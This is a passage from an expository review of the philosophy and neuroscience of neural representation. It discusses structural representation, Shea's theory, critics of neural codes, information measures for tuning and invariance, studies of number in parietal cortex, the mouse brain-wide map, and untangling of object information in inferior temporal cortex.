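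Ward applies the idea to states that direct action. The firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes one muscle more likely to contract, and Ward regards it as a mere trigger. A state in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, may lead to a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object. Saying that this state represents grasping explains how the animal gets the same result in different circumstances. A firing pin does one thing in response to one thing, so it has no such flexibility to explain. Burge's version of the test also fits the transformation criterion well, because a state can stay constant across many views only if earlier processing has removed the differences between them.

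### Maps and the problem of cheap resemblance

Ramsey's favoured kind of representation is now usually called structural representation. It consists of a set of internal states whose relations to one another mirror relations among things in the world, and a system that uses this match. A road map is the standard example, because the distances between its dots mirror the distances between towns. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. The match need not be visible. Craik gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like a tide but worked like one in the respects that mattered.

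To state the idea more exactly, let f pair each internal state with something in the world. The two sides correspond if, for all the paired states a and b,

a R b → f(a) R* f(b)

Here R is a relation between internal states and R* is a relation between things in the world. On an ordinary map, R could be "is to the left of" and R* could be "is west of". In a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, R could be the tendency of two place cells to become active together, and R* could be the closeness of the two places where they fire.

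The problem is that correspondences like this are everywhere. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. If we pair a thousand pebbles with a thousand Indian towns at random, and call two pebbles "linked" when their towns are less than fifty miles apart, the links between the pebbles perfectly match the distances between the towns by definition. Morgan makes the same point with a map of the New York subway, which might match the connections among some group of neurons in the reader's brain but surely does not represent them.

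Ramsey answers that what a scientist is trying to explain determines what an internal map represents. If the scientist wants to know how a rat finds its way home, the map represents the rat's surroundings and not some stars in Andromeda. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied them.

Shea proposes a test that does not depend on the scientist. A correspondence matters only if the relation between the internal states makes a systematic difference to later processing, and the relation in the world matters to what the system does. The pebbles fail this test because nothing responds to the "links" between them. The Survey of India was an achievement because it put marks on paper at distances that people could easily see, and those distances matched ones on the ground that mattered to the colonial government. Shea argues that the rat's place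 cells also pass, because later processing treats the joint activity of two of them as a single step when it calculates the shortest route.

An animal may not use a correspondence even when it is obvious. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is, and dances vary systematically with the direction of the nectar. But a bee that watches a dance flies off in response to that dance alone, without comparing it with others. Shea therefore holds that the dance represents the location of nectar by correlating with it, but is not a structural representation.

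This distinction helps answer Morgan's objection that structural representations are no different from the receptors Ramsey dismissed. The possible heights of the mercury in a thermometer mirror the order of temperatures, with higher columns for higher temperatures. If that is enough for structural representation, every receptor qualifies, and Morgan finds such representations even in plants. On Shea's account, a device that acts on one temperature reading at a time is like the bee, whereas the rat uses relations among several cells to make a single decision. Even so, a plant or simple machine that combined several states in this way would qualify, so Morgan may be right that structural representation is not distinctively mental. Artiga (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that on any interpretation it is unclear whether the concept can serve the theoretical purposes philosophers have for it.

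### Has anyone observed a neural representation?

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, rather than merely inferring them, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons.

One of Thomson and Piccinini's arguments uses the theorem that processing cannot increase mutual information. In a memory task, an animal has to respond to a stimulus that is no longer present. If there are two equally likely stimuli and the animal is right 80 per cent of the time for each, its answers carry about 0.28 bits about the stimulus, as in the example of the coarse MT cell. If the answers depend on an internal state left over from the stimulus, that state must also carry at least 0.28 bits. Thomson and Piccinini add that removing the animal's brain would easily show this dependence.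 The argument is sound, but it establishes only a minimum amount of information, and leaves open which cells carry it and in what format.

Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed a *structural* representation in the brain. He uses Paweł Gładziejewski's test, which has four conditions. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, the similarity must guide action, it must be able to do so when the target is not affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin thinks a single cell's response fails the first condition, because nobody has found a non-arbitrary way to divide it into parts that could correspond to parts of an edge or a face.

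Maps in the cortex look more promising. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the part of the cortex that handles touch contains a distorted layout of the body. Piccinini has argued that such maps are structural representations. Facchin replies that the brain does not use the layout. A cell affects behaviour through its inputs, outputs and connections, so moving the cells around while keeping all of these the same would not change the animal's behaviour.

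Facchin also cites an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) connected a ring of infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. In some rats the connections followed the body map, so that the front sensor stimulated the region for the head, and in others they did not. All the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart well, but those whose connections followed the map learned faster. Facchin takes this result as evidence that the layout does not guide action. It is weaker evidence than the argument about connections, because the experimenters changed which sensor fed which cells but did not move the cells. The difference in learning speed also suggests that the usual arrangement matters somewhat, at least at first.

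The rat's hippocampus is harder for Facchin to dismiss, because the relation there is between cells that activate one another, and changing it would change the rat's behaviour, so he relies on a different objection. In a proper map each dot stands for one place, but place cells also respond to odours and to the timing of events, and MT cells respond to the position, size, speed and depth of a stimulus as well as its direction. A map still works if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if nearly every dot stands for more than one place.

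This objection seems too strong. A cell that responds to several things can belong to a much more specific pattern of activity. For example, a decoder could separate direction from reward in Ruff and colleagues' MT recordings. Facchin argues that the activity of whole populations fails the test too, but that does not follow from the mixed responses of single cells alone.

The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Thomson and Piccinini could be right that experimenters observe states that carry information and affect behaviour, and Facchin could also be right that few of these states work like maps. Whether they work like maps matters for more than terminology, because it affects the case for treating content as a cause. In Egan's adding machine, only the physical states are causes, not the numbers they represent. But moving a dot on a map changes both what the map represents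 and where a traveller who follows it ends up, so content seems to have effects of its own. Philosophers who want neural content to be a cause therefore have a strong reason to hope that the brain contains maps.

### Shea's theory

Shea's 2018 theory allows for both kinds of relation. It begins with what Shea calls a system's task functions, which are outcomes that meet two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. Second, natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival must have stabilised the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

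The system must then achieve this outcome by an internal process that exploits a relation between its states and the world, either a correlation or a structural correspondence. For correlations, a state R represents a condition C if the correlation between them directly helps explain how the system performs its task function. With two kinds of relation and four sources of functions, there are eight ways for a state to get its content, and Shea does not insist that one formula cover them all.

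A rat that once found food in one place can return there from many starting points and by many routes, so the outcome is robust. The food reinforced going there, so learning has stabilised the outcome. While the rat runs, its place cells correlate with its location, and other states correlate with where it found the food. The joint activity of place cells corresponds to which places are close together, which lets the rat choose a short route. All three relations help explain how the rat reaches the food, so on Shea's theory all three give rise to content.

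The theory combines this report's three criteria. Correlation is a form of responsiveness. The theory also involves transformation, because later processing must be sensitive to the states in a way that suits what they represent, and causal efficacy, because the states must contribute to the outcome. In the dots task, activity that varies with direction but plays no part in the monkey's answer would not represent direction for that task, however well an experimenter could decode direction from it.

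In his response to critics, Shea argues that the ingredients of his account occur together in nature for a reason, which answers the suspicion that he has merely combined three separate definitions. Selection and learning favour systems that get the same result under varying conditions, and a good way to do that is to exploit relations to the world through internal computation.

The theory also has testable consequences. Suppose the brain uses the colour and motion of small patches to work out how a whole surface is moving. If it gets the colour of a patch wrong, it will probably get the motion of the surface wrong too. But if there is no feedback, an error that first arises at the later stage should not affect how the brain represents the patch's colour. One would expect this pattern if the states are real vehicles of content that the brain processes in steps.

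Shea leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states, which may need a different theory. The standard is also hard to meet, because a researcher would have to know an animal's task functions, how its brain performs them and which relations the brain exploits. Most recording experiments provide only part of this information.

### Can neuroscience do without representations?

In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticizes the common claim that a neuron's firing encodes some property, such as the direction of motion. He objects that this holds only under the conditions of a particular experiment. If the size, speed and position of moving dots stay fixed, an MT cell's firing rate may be a good guide to their direction. Outside the laboratory, all of these vary, so the rate alone does not determine the direction. Brette adds that a code is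 useless to anyone who does not already know what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows, having chosen the stimulus, but the rest of the brain receives only impulses. Finally, Brette thinks impulses should be treated as events that act on other cells at particular moments in a network full of loops, rather than as messages passing along a line.

The first point is a serious problem for anyone who reads content off a single cell's responses, but less so for populations, which can distinguish properties that a single cell's responses do not. On the second, Shea would deny that anything in the brain has to know what its states mean. A bee that follows a dance needs only a disposition to fly the right way, and the dance has its meaning partly because bees respond to it that way. Shea also allows features of a looping process, such as the difference in timing between two rhythms, to carry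 content. Brette's argument is therefore best read as a case against codes, not against representation in general. Brette thinks that perception requires an internal model, and objects that codes lack the structure to provide one.

Other critics want to remove representations altogether. Downey (2017), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, makes the attempt with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. It does this by approximating a rule from probability theory:

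P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis about what is causing the input, and e is the input. P(h) is the hypothesis's prior probability, P(e | h) is its likelihood, and P(h | e) is its posterior probability, which is its probability given the input. Suppose an animal glimpsed in a street is either a cat or a leopard, and one such animal in a thousand is a leopard. If a blurred glimpse of spots is twenty times as probable with a leopard as with a cat, the probability that the animal is a leopard is still only about 2 per cent.

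Downey, drawing on work by Nico Orlandi, thinks predictive processing does not involve representations, although a prediction seems to be a prediction of something. Each level of the brain's hierarchy sends predictions to the level just below and errors to the level just above. Downey argues that these signals therefore concern only neighbouring activity and are relays in Ramsey's sense. Downey treats priors and likelihoods as biases in how the network settles, and compares them to the pump in a garden fountain, which keeps most of the water in the lower bowl without representing anything.

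Orlandi does not go as far as Downey. Orlandi counts the winning hypothesis, in this case "cat", as a representation because it is about something beyond the senses, can occur when no cat is there, and guides action. Downey replies that this assumes the mind is confined to the brain, which some theorists deny. Where talk of representation remains indispensable, Downey treats it as a useful fiction. This position is awkward because scientists who cannot explain perception without a posit would normally take that as a reason to think the posit is real.

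Some useful behaviour needs no representations, as Shea accepts. Shea (2022) reports an objection from the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who opposes Shea's use of representations where they seem unnecessary for explaining behaviour. Whether they are necessary has to be settled case by case.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of Shea's account but denies that it needs content. Shea explains a frog's success by saying that an internal state correlates with flies, that the frog's brain processes the state in a certain way, and that the frog gets food as a result. Egan argues that adding that the state *represents* a fly only summarizes this explanation conveniently. Shea had already considered a similar objection in the 2018 book, and answered that it concedes everything that matters and disputes only the word. Shea thinks that an explanation from these correlations and functions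 already explains success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. Egan denies that the dispute is verbal, arguing that the correlations provide the explanation and the content adds nothing to it.

Egan's second argument is about which content to assign. The frog's state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Shea assigns the content "nutritious flying object" because the correlation with food directly explains how the frog gets fed. The correlation with small dark moving things explains this only if we add that such things are usually food. Egan sees Shea's choice as reflecting theorists' preference for simpler explanations rather than a fact about the frog.

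The frog example gives Shea's view some support. In a pond full of pellets, the frog's state still correlates with small dark things as well as ever, but its correlation with food is much weaker, and the frog goes hungry. Whether the frog eats depends on the correlation with food, regardless of what anyone prefers. But this only helps Shea if feeding is what needs explaining. Egan notes that "moving wormlike stimulus" is a better description than "toad food" for the responses of the toad's T5.2 cells. Shea's theory deals with this by tying content to task functions, but it remains open whether an animal's task functions alone can settle what its states represent, or whether the scientist's choice of what to explain always plays a part.

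## Recordings that test what a neural response tracks

The philosophical debate about what the frog's signal means relies on physiologists' earlier findings about what triggers it. The usual method is to show an animal many versions of a stimulus, change one feature at a time, and record how its cells respond. As Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, some researchers start with a feature, such as faces, and look for activity that varies with it. Others start with a cell and look for the feature its activity varies with.

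### Tuning curves

A researcher who wants to know how a V1 cell responds to the angle of a line might show lines at a dozen angles, repeat each one many times, and average the cell's firing for each angle. The curve through these averages is the cell's tuning curve. It is often roughly bell-shaped, so a simple formula can summarize it:

f(s) = A exp[ −(s − s₀)² / 2σ² ]

Here s is the angle of the line, s₀ is the angle at which the cell fires most, A is its firing rate at that angle, and σ sets the width of the bell curve. Other cells have no preferred value and either fire more or fire less as the feature increases.

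Even a sharply tuned cell's firing rate can be ambiguous. Pohl and colleagues report that the contrast of a pattern affects the height of a V1 cell's tuning curve but not its preferred angle or, in most studies, its width. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second for a vertical line at full contrast and 20 times for a line tilted by 20 degrees. If lowering the contrast halves the whole curve, the cell also fires 20 times a second for a faint vertical line, so its firing rate doesn't distinguish that line from the tilted one at full contrast.

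A second cell with the same curve centred on the tilted line resolves the ambiguity. The two cells fire at 20 and 10 impulses a second for the faint vertical line, and at 20 and 40 for the bold tilted line. The ratio of their firing rates depends on the angle, not the contrast. Similarly, Berens and colleagues (2012) could decode orientation from real V1 populations regardless of contrast, although the responses of individual cells varied with contrast.

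A tuning curve shows how a response varies with the feature the experimenter changed, under whatever conditions the experimenter held fixed. Brette criticized neural codes for this reason. To answer his criticism, researchers need to measure how the response depends on other features too.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for representation by four relations that a neural response r can have to the feature s that it may represent, to other features n, and to later processing. They define three of these with the information measures introduced earlier:

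sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. When sensitivity is 1, an observer could read the feature off the response without error. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. In the third formula, H(r|s) is the variability left in the response once s is known, and I(n;r|s) is the part of it that n accounts for. Invariance is 1 if changes in n make no difference to the response at any given value of s.

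All three measures run from 0 to 1. The coarse MT cell described earlier carried 0.28 bits about the direction of the dots, and direction and firing each had one bit of uncertainty, so its sensitivity and specificity to direction are both 0.28. (In medicine, the same two words refer to different quantities, the rates at which a test gives correct positive and negative results.) Pohl and colleagues do not expect real responses to score 1. Someone who is bad at telling trees apart may often represent other trees as beeches, but the neural response involved could still be more sensitive to species than to any other feature.

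The fourth relation, functionality, holds when later processes use the information that r carries about s. This is a causal claim, and recordings alone cannot establish it.

The paper's running example is a person who looks at apples and decides which to eat while researchers record the person's brain activity. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and a cell fires at 0 or 10 impulses a second for an unripe apple and at 20 or 30 for a ripe one, with all four rates equally common. Ripeness has one bit of uncertainty and the firing rate has two. The mutual information is one bit, because any of the four rates reveals whether the apple is ripe. Sensitivity is therefore 1/1 = 1, and specificity is 1/2 = 0.5.

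So half of the cell's variability comes from something other than ripeness, but the specificity doesn't show what. Suppose half the apples are red and half green, independently of ripeness, and the cell fires at the higher rate of each pair for red ones. Among apples of the same ripeness, colour explains the whole remaining bit, so the cell's invariance to colour is 1 − 1/1 = 0. If the remaining bit is instead random noise, colour explains none of it and the invariance is 1 − 0/1 = 1.

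In either case, an observer could pick out the ripe apples perfectly by checking whether the cell fires more than 15 times a second. A response that fails the test of invariance can therefore still be used to get an invariant answer, which matters for the dispute about number below.

Of these measures, sensitivity expresses the report's criterion of responsiveness as a fraction, while invariance and specificity are closer to its criterion of transformation. Processing cannot add information about the world, so sensitivity can only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next. Pohl and colleagues point out that specificity to complex features and invariance to simple ones both tend to rise across these stages. Cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision, can respond to an object's category however the object is turned, which no cell in the retina does.

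### Confounds

Colour and ripeness were independent in the last example, but in most orchards they are correlated. Suppose that 90 per cent of red apples and 10 per cent of green ones are ripe, with equal numbers of each colour. A cell that fires for red apples but not green ones then carries about 0.53 bits about ripeness, nearly twice what the MT cell carried about direction. A researcher who recorded only the apples' ripeness, and not their colour, would probably report that the cell tracks ripeness.

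Colour is a confound here, meaning another feature that varies with the one under study and could explain the result. The remedy is to compare apples of the same colour. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting measure conditional sensitivity:

I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

The cell fires equally for ripe and unripe red apples and is silent for all green ones. Its sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed is therefore 0. This comparison would be impossible if every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe. The researcher would then have to find a variety that can be green when ripe.

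Holding a feature fixed can also reveal hidden information. Suppose colour and ripeness are independent again, and a cell fires only for apples whose colour is misleading, meaning those that are green and ripe or red and unripe. Its firing alone reveals nothing about ripeness, because half the apples it fires for are ripe. But its firing and the apple's colour together determine whether the apple is ripe. Pohl and colleagues treat a case with this structure as a representation of the combination and of neither feature by itself.

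| What the cell's firing depends on | Sensitivity to ripeness | Specificity to ripeness | Invariance to colour | Sensitivity to ripeness with colour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness and colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ripeness and noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour only, where colour predicts ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the colour is misleading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of these calculations can rule out that the response tracks a feature nobody measured. Experimenters also have to separate features that occur together in nature, so they often use unnatural stimuli, and responses to those may not carry over outside the laboratory.

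### Faces and places

Kanwisher and colleagues (1997) identified the fusiform face area with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The area was more active when people looked at faces than at other objects, such as houses. This shows some sensitivity to faces, but Pohl and colleagues observe that comparing averages does not show how much information the activity carries.

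Evidence for the other two measures was less direct. The area responded to faces seen from the front and from the side, which suggests invariance to viewing angle, and did not respond to houses, which suggests specificity. Both inferences depend partly on not finding a difference, and coarse measurements can miss a difference that exists. For example, two stimuli can produce the same average activity in an area but different patterns of activity across its cells.

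One way to test for invariance relies on the fact that a neural response usually weakens when the same stimulus repeats and recovers when a property the cells are sensitive to changes. Grill-Spector and colleagues (1999) applied this to the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. Changes in an object's lighting or viewpoint restored the response more than changes in its position or size did. Since the method could detect changes in lighting and viewpoint, the weaker recovery after changes in position or size is better evidence of invariance than simply failing to find a difference.

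Better measurements would not solve the disjunction problem. If the fusiform face area (FFA) responded identically to faces and sockets, it would score higher on both sensitivity and specificity for "a face or a socket" than for "a face". Pohl and colleagues say they did not design their framework to settle what a representation is.

Recordings of place cells involve a different confound. The first place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971, might have been responding only to a smell or sight at one spot. Later work found that many place cells still fire in the same place when particular visual, olfactory or auditory cues change. By 1993, Wilson and McNaughton could infer a rat's position throughout the area they studied from the combined activity of its place cells.

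If the reward and landmarks never move, a spot's position in the room is perfectly correlated with its position relative to the reward, so recordings can't show which of the two a cell tracks. Gothard and colleagues (1996) separated them. Some cells fired at a fixed place in the environment whatever happened to the reward and landmarks, while others fired at a fixed position relative to them. Later researchers stimulated face and place cells directly, which bears on whether the brain uses these responses.

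### Number in the parietal cortex

Monkeys, human infants and many other animals can judge roughly how many things they see without counting them. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, is the leading candidate for where the primate brain does this. It contains LIP, the area from the dots task, and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) at the bottom of the groove. Researchers first looked there because damage to the parietal lobe can leave people unable to handle quantities.

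Nieder and Miller (2004) found cells in monkeys' parietal cortex with tuning curves for number. One cell might fire most for four dots, less for three or five, and less again for two or six. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found cells whose firing instead rose or fell steadily with the number of dots, from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within a tenth of a second and did not depend on the dots' size, density or colour. In computer models of number perception, units with this graded response feed into units with preferred numbers, so the two kinds of cell may be successive steps of one process.

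In *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, Viswanathan and Nieder (2013) tested whether monkeys have number cells only because of months of training on number. They recorded from monkeys without such training and still found cells with preferred numbers in VIP and the prefrontal cortex. The signal appeared earlier in VIP.

Number is unusually hard to vary on its own. Adding dots of the same size increases the total area they cover, and keeping that area constant requires smaller dots. Researchers therefore use several sets of pictures that hold different features constant, and look for responses that follow number in all of them. Nieder's group did this for density, shape and area, and later found parietal cells that responded to number in both sights and sounds. Responding to both is strong evidence that these cells track number, because a series of tones has no surface area.

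Results from human brains have been less clear. Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Numerosity is topographically mapped in the human parietal cortex*, used a powerful scanner to find a map in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond most strongly to neighbouring numbers, and described it as robust to changes in simple visual features. Yet Pohl and colleagues cite the group's results from the same year as evidence against invariance, because a patch's preferred number depended on the size of the items. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the map might keep its overall order while each patch's preferred number shifts slightly.

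The group then looked for a map of object size. *Topographic representations of object size* reports one that largely overlaps the number map, and its size preferences correlate with number preferences. Pinel and colleagues (2004) had already found that activity in overlapping parts of the parietal cortex depended both on the number a written numeral stood for and on the numeral's size on the screen. A sceptic can therefore say that the parietal cortex represents some general quantity, a mixture of "many" and "big", and that this quantity looks like number only when experimenters vary number.

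There are two reasons not to accept the sceptic's view yet. First, the size and number maps differ in the shape of their tuning curves and in how much cortex is devoted to large and small values, and *Topographic representations of object size* concludes that the tuning comes from distinct mechanisms. Second, a population of neurons can carry number and size together in a way that lets later stages extract number alone, as the two V1 cells did for angle and contrast. Pohl and colleagues think this could reconcile the findings, especially if cells become tuned specifically to number only when the task requires it. That is plausible, but a claim that invariance appears whenever it is needed will be hard to test by recording alone.

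Perfect invariance may also be the wrong thing to expect. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (DeWind, Peng and colleagues, 2017), monkeys had to choose the display with more red dots. They were right about 88 per cent of the time when the larger number of red dots also covered more area, but only 78 per cent when the areas were equal. If size affects an animal's judgements of number, it could well affect the internal states behind those judgements too. A parietal response completely unaffected by size would then match the animal's behaviour less well.

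In that experiment, DeWind and colleagues tested whether monkeys need VIP and LIP to judge number. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one of these areas on one side of the brain. Two monkeys did the number task mixed with a colour task, in which they chose the redder of two similar displays. Both tasks required the same eye movements and were about equally difficult, so if the areas were even partly specialized for number, the injections should have impaired performance on the number task more.

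It did not. Silencing VIP slowed responses in both tasks when the displays were on the side opposite the injection, but left accuracy unchanged. Silencing LIP reduced accuracy on that side from about 86 to 81 per cent late in the sessions, and one analysis found slightly more harm to the colour task than to the number task.

DeWind and colleagues are cautious about this result. They had no third task that the drug left intact, so they could not fully exclude a mild problem with orienting to one side. The monkeys may also have judged "reddishness" as a magnitude, in which case both tasks would have used the same mechanism for comparing quantities. Other areas with number cells, such as the prefrontal cortex, were still working. Even so, the result leaves little support for the idea that the areas treated with the drug matter to number in particular.

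The best evidence on the other side comes from Sawamura and colleagues (2010), who silenced number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex. As DeWind and colleagues describe it, the experiment silenced area 5, a different parietal area from VIP, and the monkeys had to make a certain number of movements instead of judging how many things they saw. The drug disrupted this task but spared a control task with the same movements, which is good evidence that area 5 helps monkeys keep count of their actions. Pohl and colleagues cite the experiment as confirmation that the parietal representation of number is functional, but it is much weaker evidence that VIP helps monkeys judge the number of dots. According to *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026), it is still unknown how the brain flexibly turns a perceived number into that number of actions.

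In people, Cappelletti and colleagues (2007, *rTMS over intraparietal sulcus disrupts numerosity processing*) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the intraparietal sulcus. Pulses on the left made people worse at comparing both numerals and arrays of dots, while pulses on the right made them better. The area evidently affects such comparisons, but other studies have found that pulses there also affect judgements of line length, so this does not show that the area is specialized for number either.

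A parietal response can therefore be sensitive to number and largely invariant to the features that most obviously accompany it. But its role in judging number remains unsettled after more than twenty years of recording. A 2021 review, *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, also urges caution in interpreting number-selective neurons because the inactivation studies conflict.

### Recordings from the whole mouse brain

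Most recordings come from places where researchers already expected to find something. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration tried to avoid this by recording across the mouse brain on a grid. They inserted fine probes 699 times in 139 mice and covered 279 brain areas. The recordings contained 621,733 units, many of them mixtures of several cells. Of these units, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those neurons, from 201 regions.

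Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a short delay. The patch was sometimes faint or absent, and for long runs of trials it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, so the mice also learned to guess the more likely side.

A decoder could identify which side the patch was on from activity in many regions, including parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that few people associate with vision. But the mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials, so the side of the patch and the mouse's choice usually matched. If the patch appeared equally often on each side and the mice were equally accurate on both, a cell that reflected only the coming choice would still carry roughly 0.3 bits of information about the side. Meshulam and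 colleagues therefore also compared trials that differed in one variable while the others stayed the same. By this test, the firing of only 0.5 per cent of neurons varied with the side of the patch, and 4 per cent varied with the mouse's choice in the tenth of a second before it moved.

Removing the confound explains only part of the difference between the two analyses. A test on one noisy cell at a time can miss a weak signal that a decoder picks up by pooling many cells. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10 per cent of neurons passed the single-cell test, possibly because many covered a different part of the mouse's view.

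Neural activity reflected movement and reward in almost every region. Meshulam and colleagues could decode wheel speed from 163 of the 201 regions, and could decode whether the mouse had just responded correctly from nearly all 201. In most regions, the activity of more than half the neurons varied with at least one movement recorded on camera, such as that of the nose, paws, pupil or tongue.

Some apparent tracking is an artefact, because two quantities that drift slowly can appear correlated even if they are unrelated. To allow for this, Meshulam and colleagues also tried to decode wheel movements recorded in other sessions, often with other mice, and counted only the accuracy above that baseline. The correction mattered most for wheel speed, because turns of the wheel are much alike and a decoder can partly predict the speed from a different mouse's brain activity.

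The experiment could not distinguish neural responses to reward from activity related to licking. Mice lick up the water they receive as a reward, and activity after a reward pulsed about ten times a second across many regions, in step with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues think movement probably explains more of this activity than the reward's value does. To separate the two, they suggest stimulating the dopamine system directly, so that the mouse gets a reward signal with nothing to lick, or recording the same licking when the mouse is no longer thirsty.

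The feedback signal also shows how far sensitivity and specificity can diverge. In many regions, the decoder distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials almost perfectly. Yet the response to reward accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in an average neuron's firing, even though no other event or movement in the model accounted for more. Pooling dozens of neurons makes a small shared signal easy to decode, even when most of the variation in their firing has other sources.

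These results count heavily against treating responsiveness as sufficient for representation, at least if "this region represents reward" is meant to explain something about the region. If responsiveness were sufficient, the statement would be true of nearly every region in the mouse brain. A region could respond to reward merely because activity spreads from other regions. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with a brain area that carries information about both an apple's ripeness and the decision to eat it, but plays no part in the decision.

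Someone who uses "representation" in Baker and colleagues' weakest sense can accept that reward is represented almost everywhere. The useful findings are then about degree and timing. Information about the side of the patch peaked early in the classical visual areas. In the visual part of the thalamus, it reached most of its strength about 34 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and in V1 after 42. In several midbrain and hindbrain regions, it built up gradually and took 100 milliseconds or more. This sequence, which a list of the regions that respond to the patch would not have shown, is consistent with later stages turning a visual signal into a decision.

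## Decoders and similarity measures that test how information is formatted

If later regions of the brain turn a visual signal into a decision, as the timing in the mouse recordings suggests, they do so without gaining information about the picture on the screen. The theorem that processing cannot increase mutual information is called the data processing inequality. Suppose a stimulus s causes a response r₁ at one stage, and the next stage computes its response r₂ from r₁ alone. Then

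I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁)

A stage that receives other inputs can exceed this limit. For example, cells that receive signals from both the eyes and the ears may hold more information about a barking dog than the visual stage before them. But these extra inputs do not explain why signals from the eye cross at least eight synapses, the junctions between neurons, on their way to the front of the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

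### Tangled and untangled responses

The steps seem to improve the format of the information. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, explain the problem geometrically. About a million cells carry signals out of the retina, so one glimpse of a face corresponds to a million firing rates, or a point in a space with a million dimensions. As the face turns, moves or comes closer, the point travels over a curved surface. Two people's faces produce two surfaces that do not meet, so the retina's output contains enough information to identify the face. But the surfaces are tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. A linear decoder can only divide the space with a flat boundary, and no flat boundary completely separates the two surfaces.

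The earlier example, in which a feature is present when exactly one of two units is 1 (an "exclusive or"), is a small version of this problem. The four possible patterns are the corners of a square. The two with the feature are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Adding the third unit lifts the corner where both units are 1 out of the square's plane, so a new plane can separate the two pairs.

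Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested how much information a linear decoder could read from inferior temporal cortex (IT). They recorded from more than 300 sites, one after another, in two monkeys that only had to watch a screen showing 77 grey-scale pictures from eight groups, including human faces, monkey faces, vehicles and food. From a single showing of a picture, a decoder using 256 sites identified the group 94 per cent of the time (chance was 12.5 per cent) and the exact picture 72 per cent of the time (chance was 1.3 per cent). It still identified the group 70 per cent of the time from a single 12.5-millisecond window, in which most sites fired no more than a couple of impulses.

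In the more important test, Hung and colleagues used 71 further sites. They trained the decoder on pictures at one size and position and tested it on the same pictures at others. Its accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent. A decoder could also use V1 activity to tell pictures apart if they never moved, but it would fail at new positions. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same kind of decoder failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. This comparison depends on how accurately the simulation models V1.

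More complicated decoders barely outperformed linear ones on the IT recordings. IT is unusual in this respect. Decoder complexity makes a large difference in early visual areas, since Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated decoders can extract an object's category even there, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

A population can be untangled without its cells being invariant. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 cells with only limited tolerance for changes in view, and a flat boundary still separated the two faces. A decoder could also recover the pose. In the textbook picture, each IT cell responds to one kind of object however it appears, which would shrink each curved surface to a point and lose the object's pose. The recordings fit the simulation better, because Hung and colleagues could also read an object's rough size and position from IT.

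Nobody knew in 2007 how the brain does the untangling. DiCarlo and Cox suggested that it first spreads the signal across more neurons, since V1 has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the retina has output cells. Extra cells that respond to combinations of inputs could do the job of the third unit in the small example. DiCarlo and Cox also suggested that the brain learns which changes to ignore from images that follow one another closely, since these usually come from the same object.

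Later processing can also put information into a format that is harder to decode linearly. Baker and colleagues describe an artificial network trained only to categorise pictures. A linear decoder could recover an object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or output layers. The total information about pose cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the part that a linear decoder could recover rose and then fell.

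### Information for a particular kind of decoder

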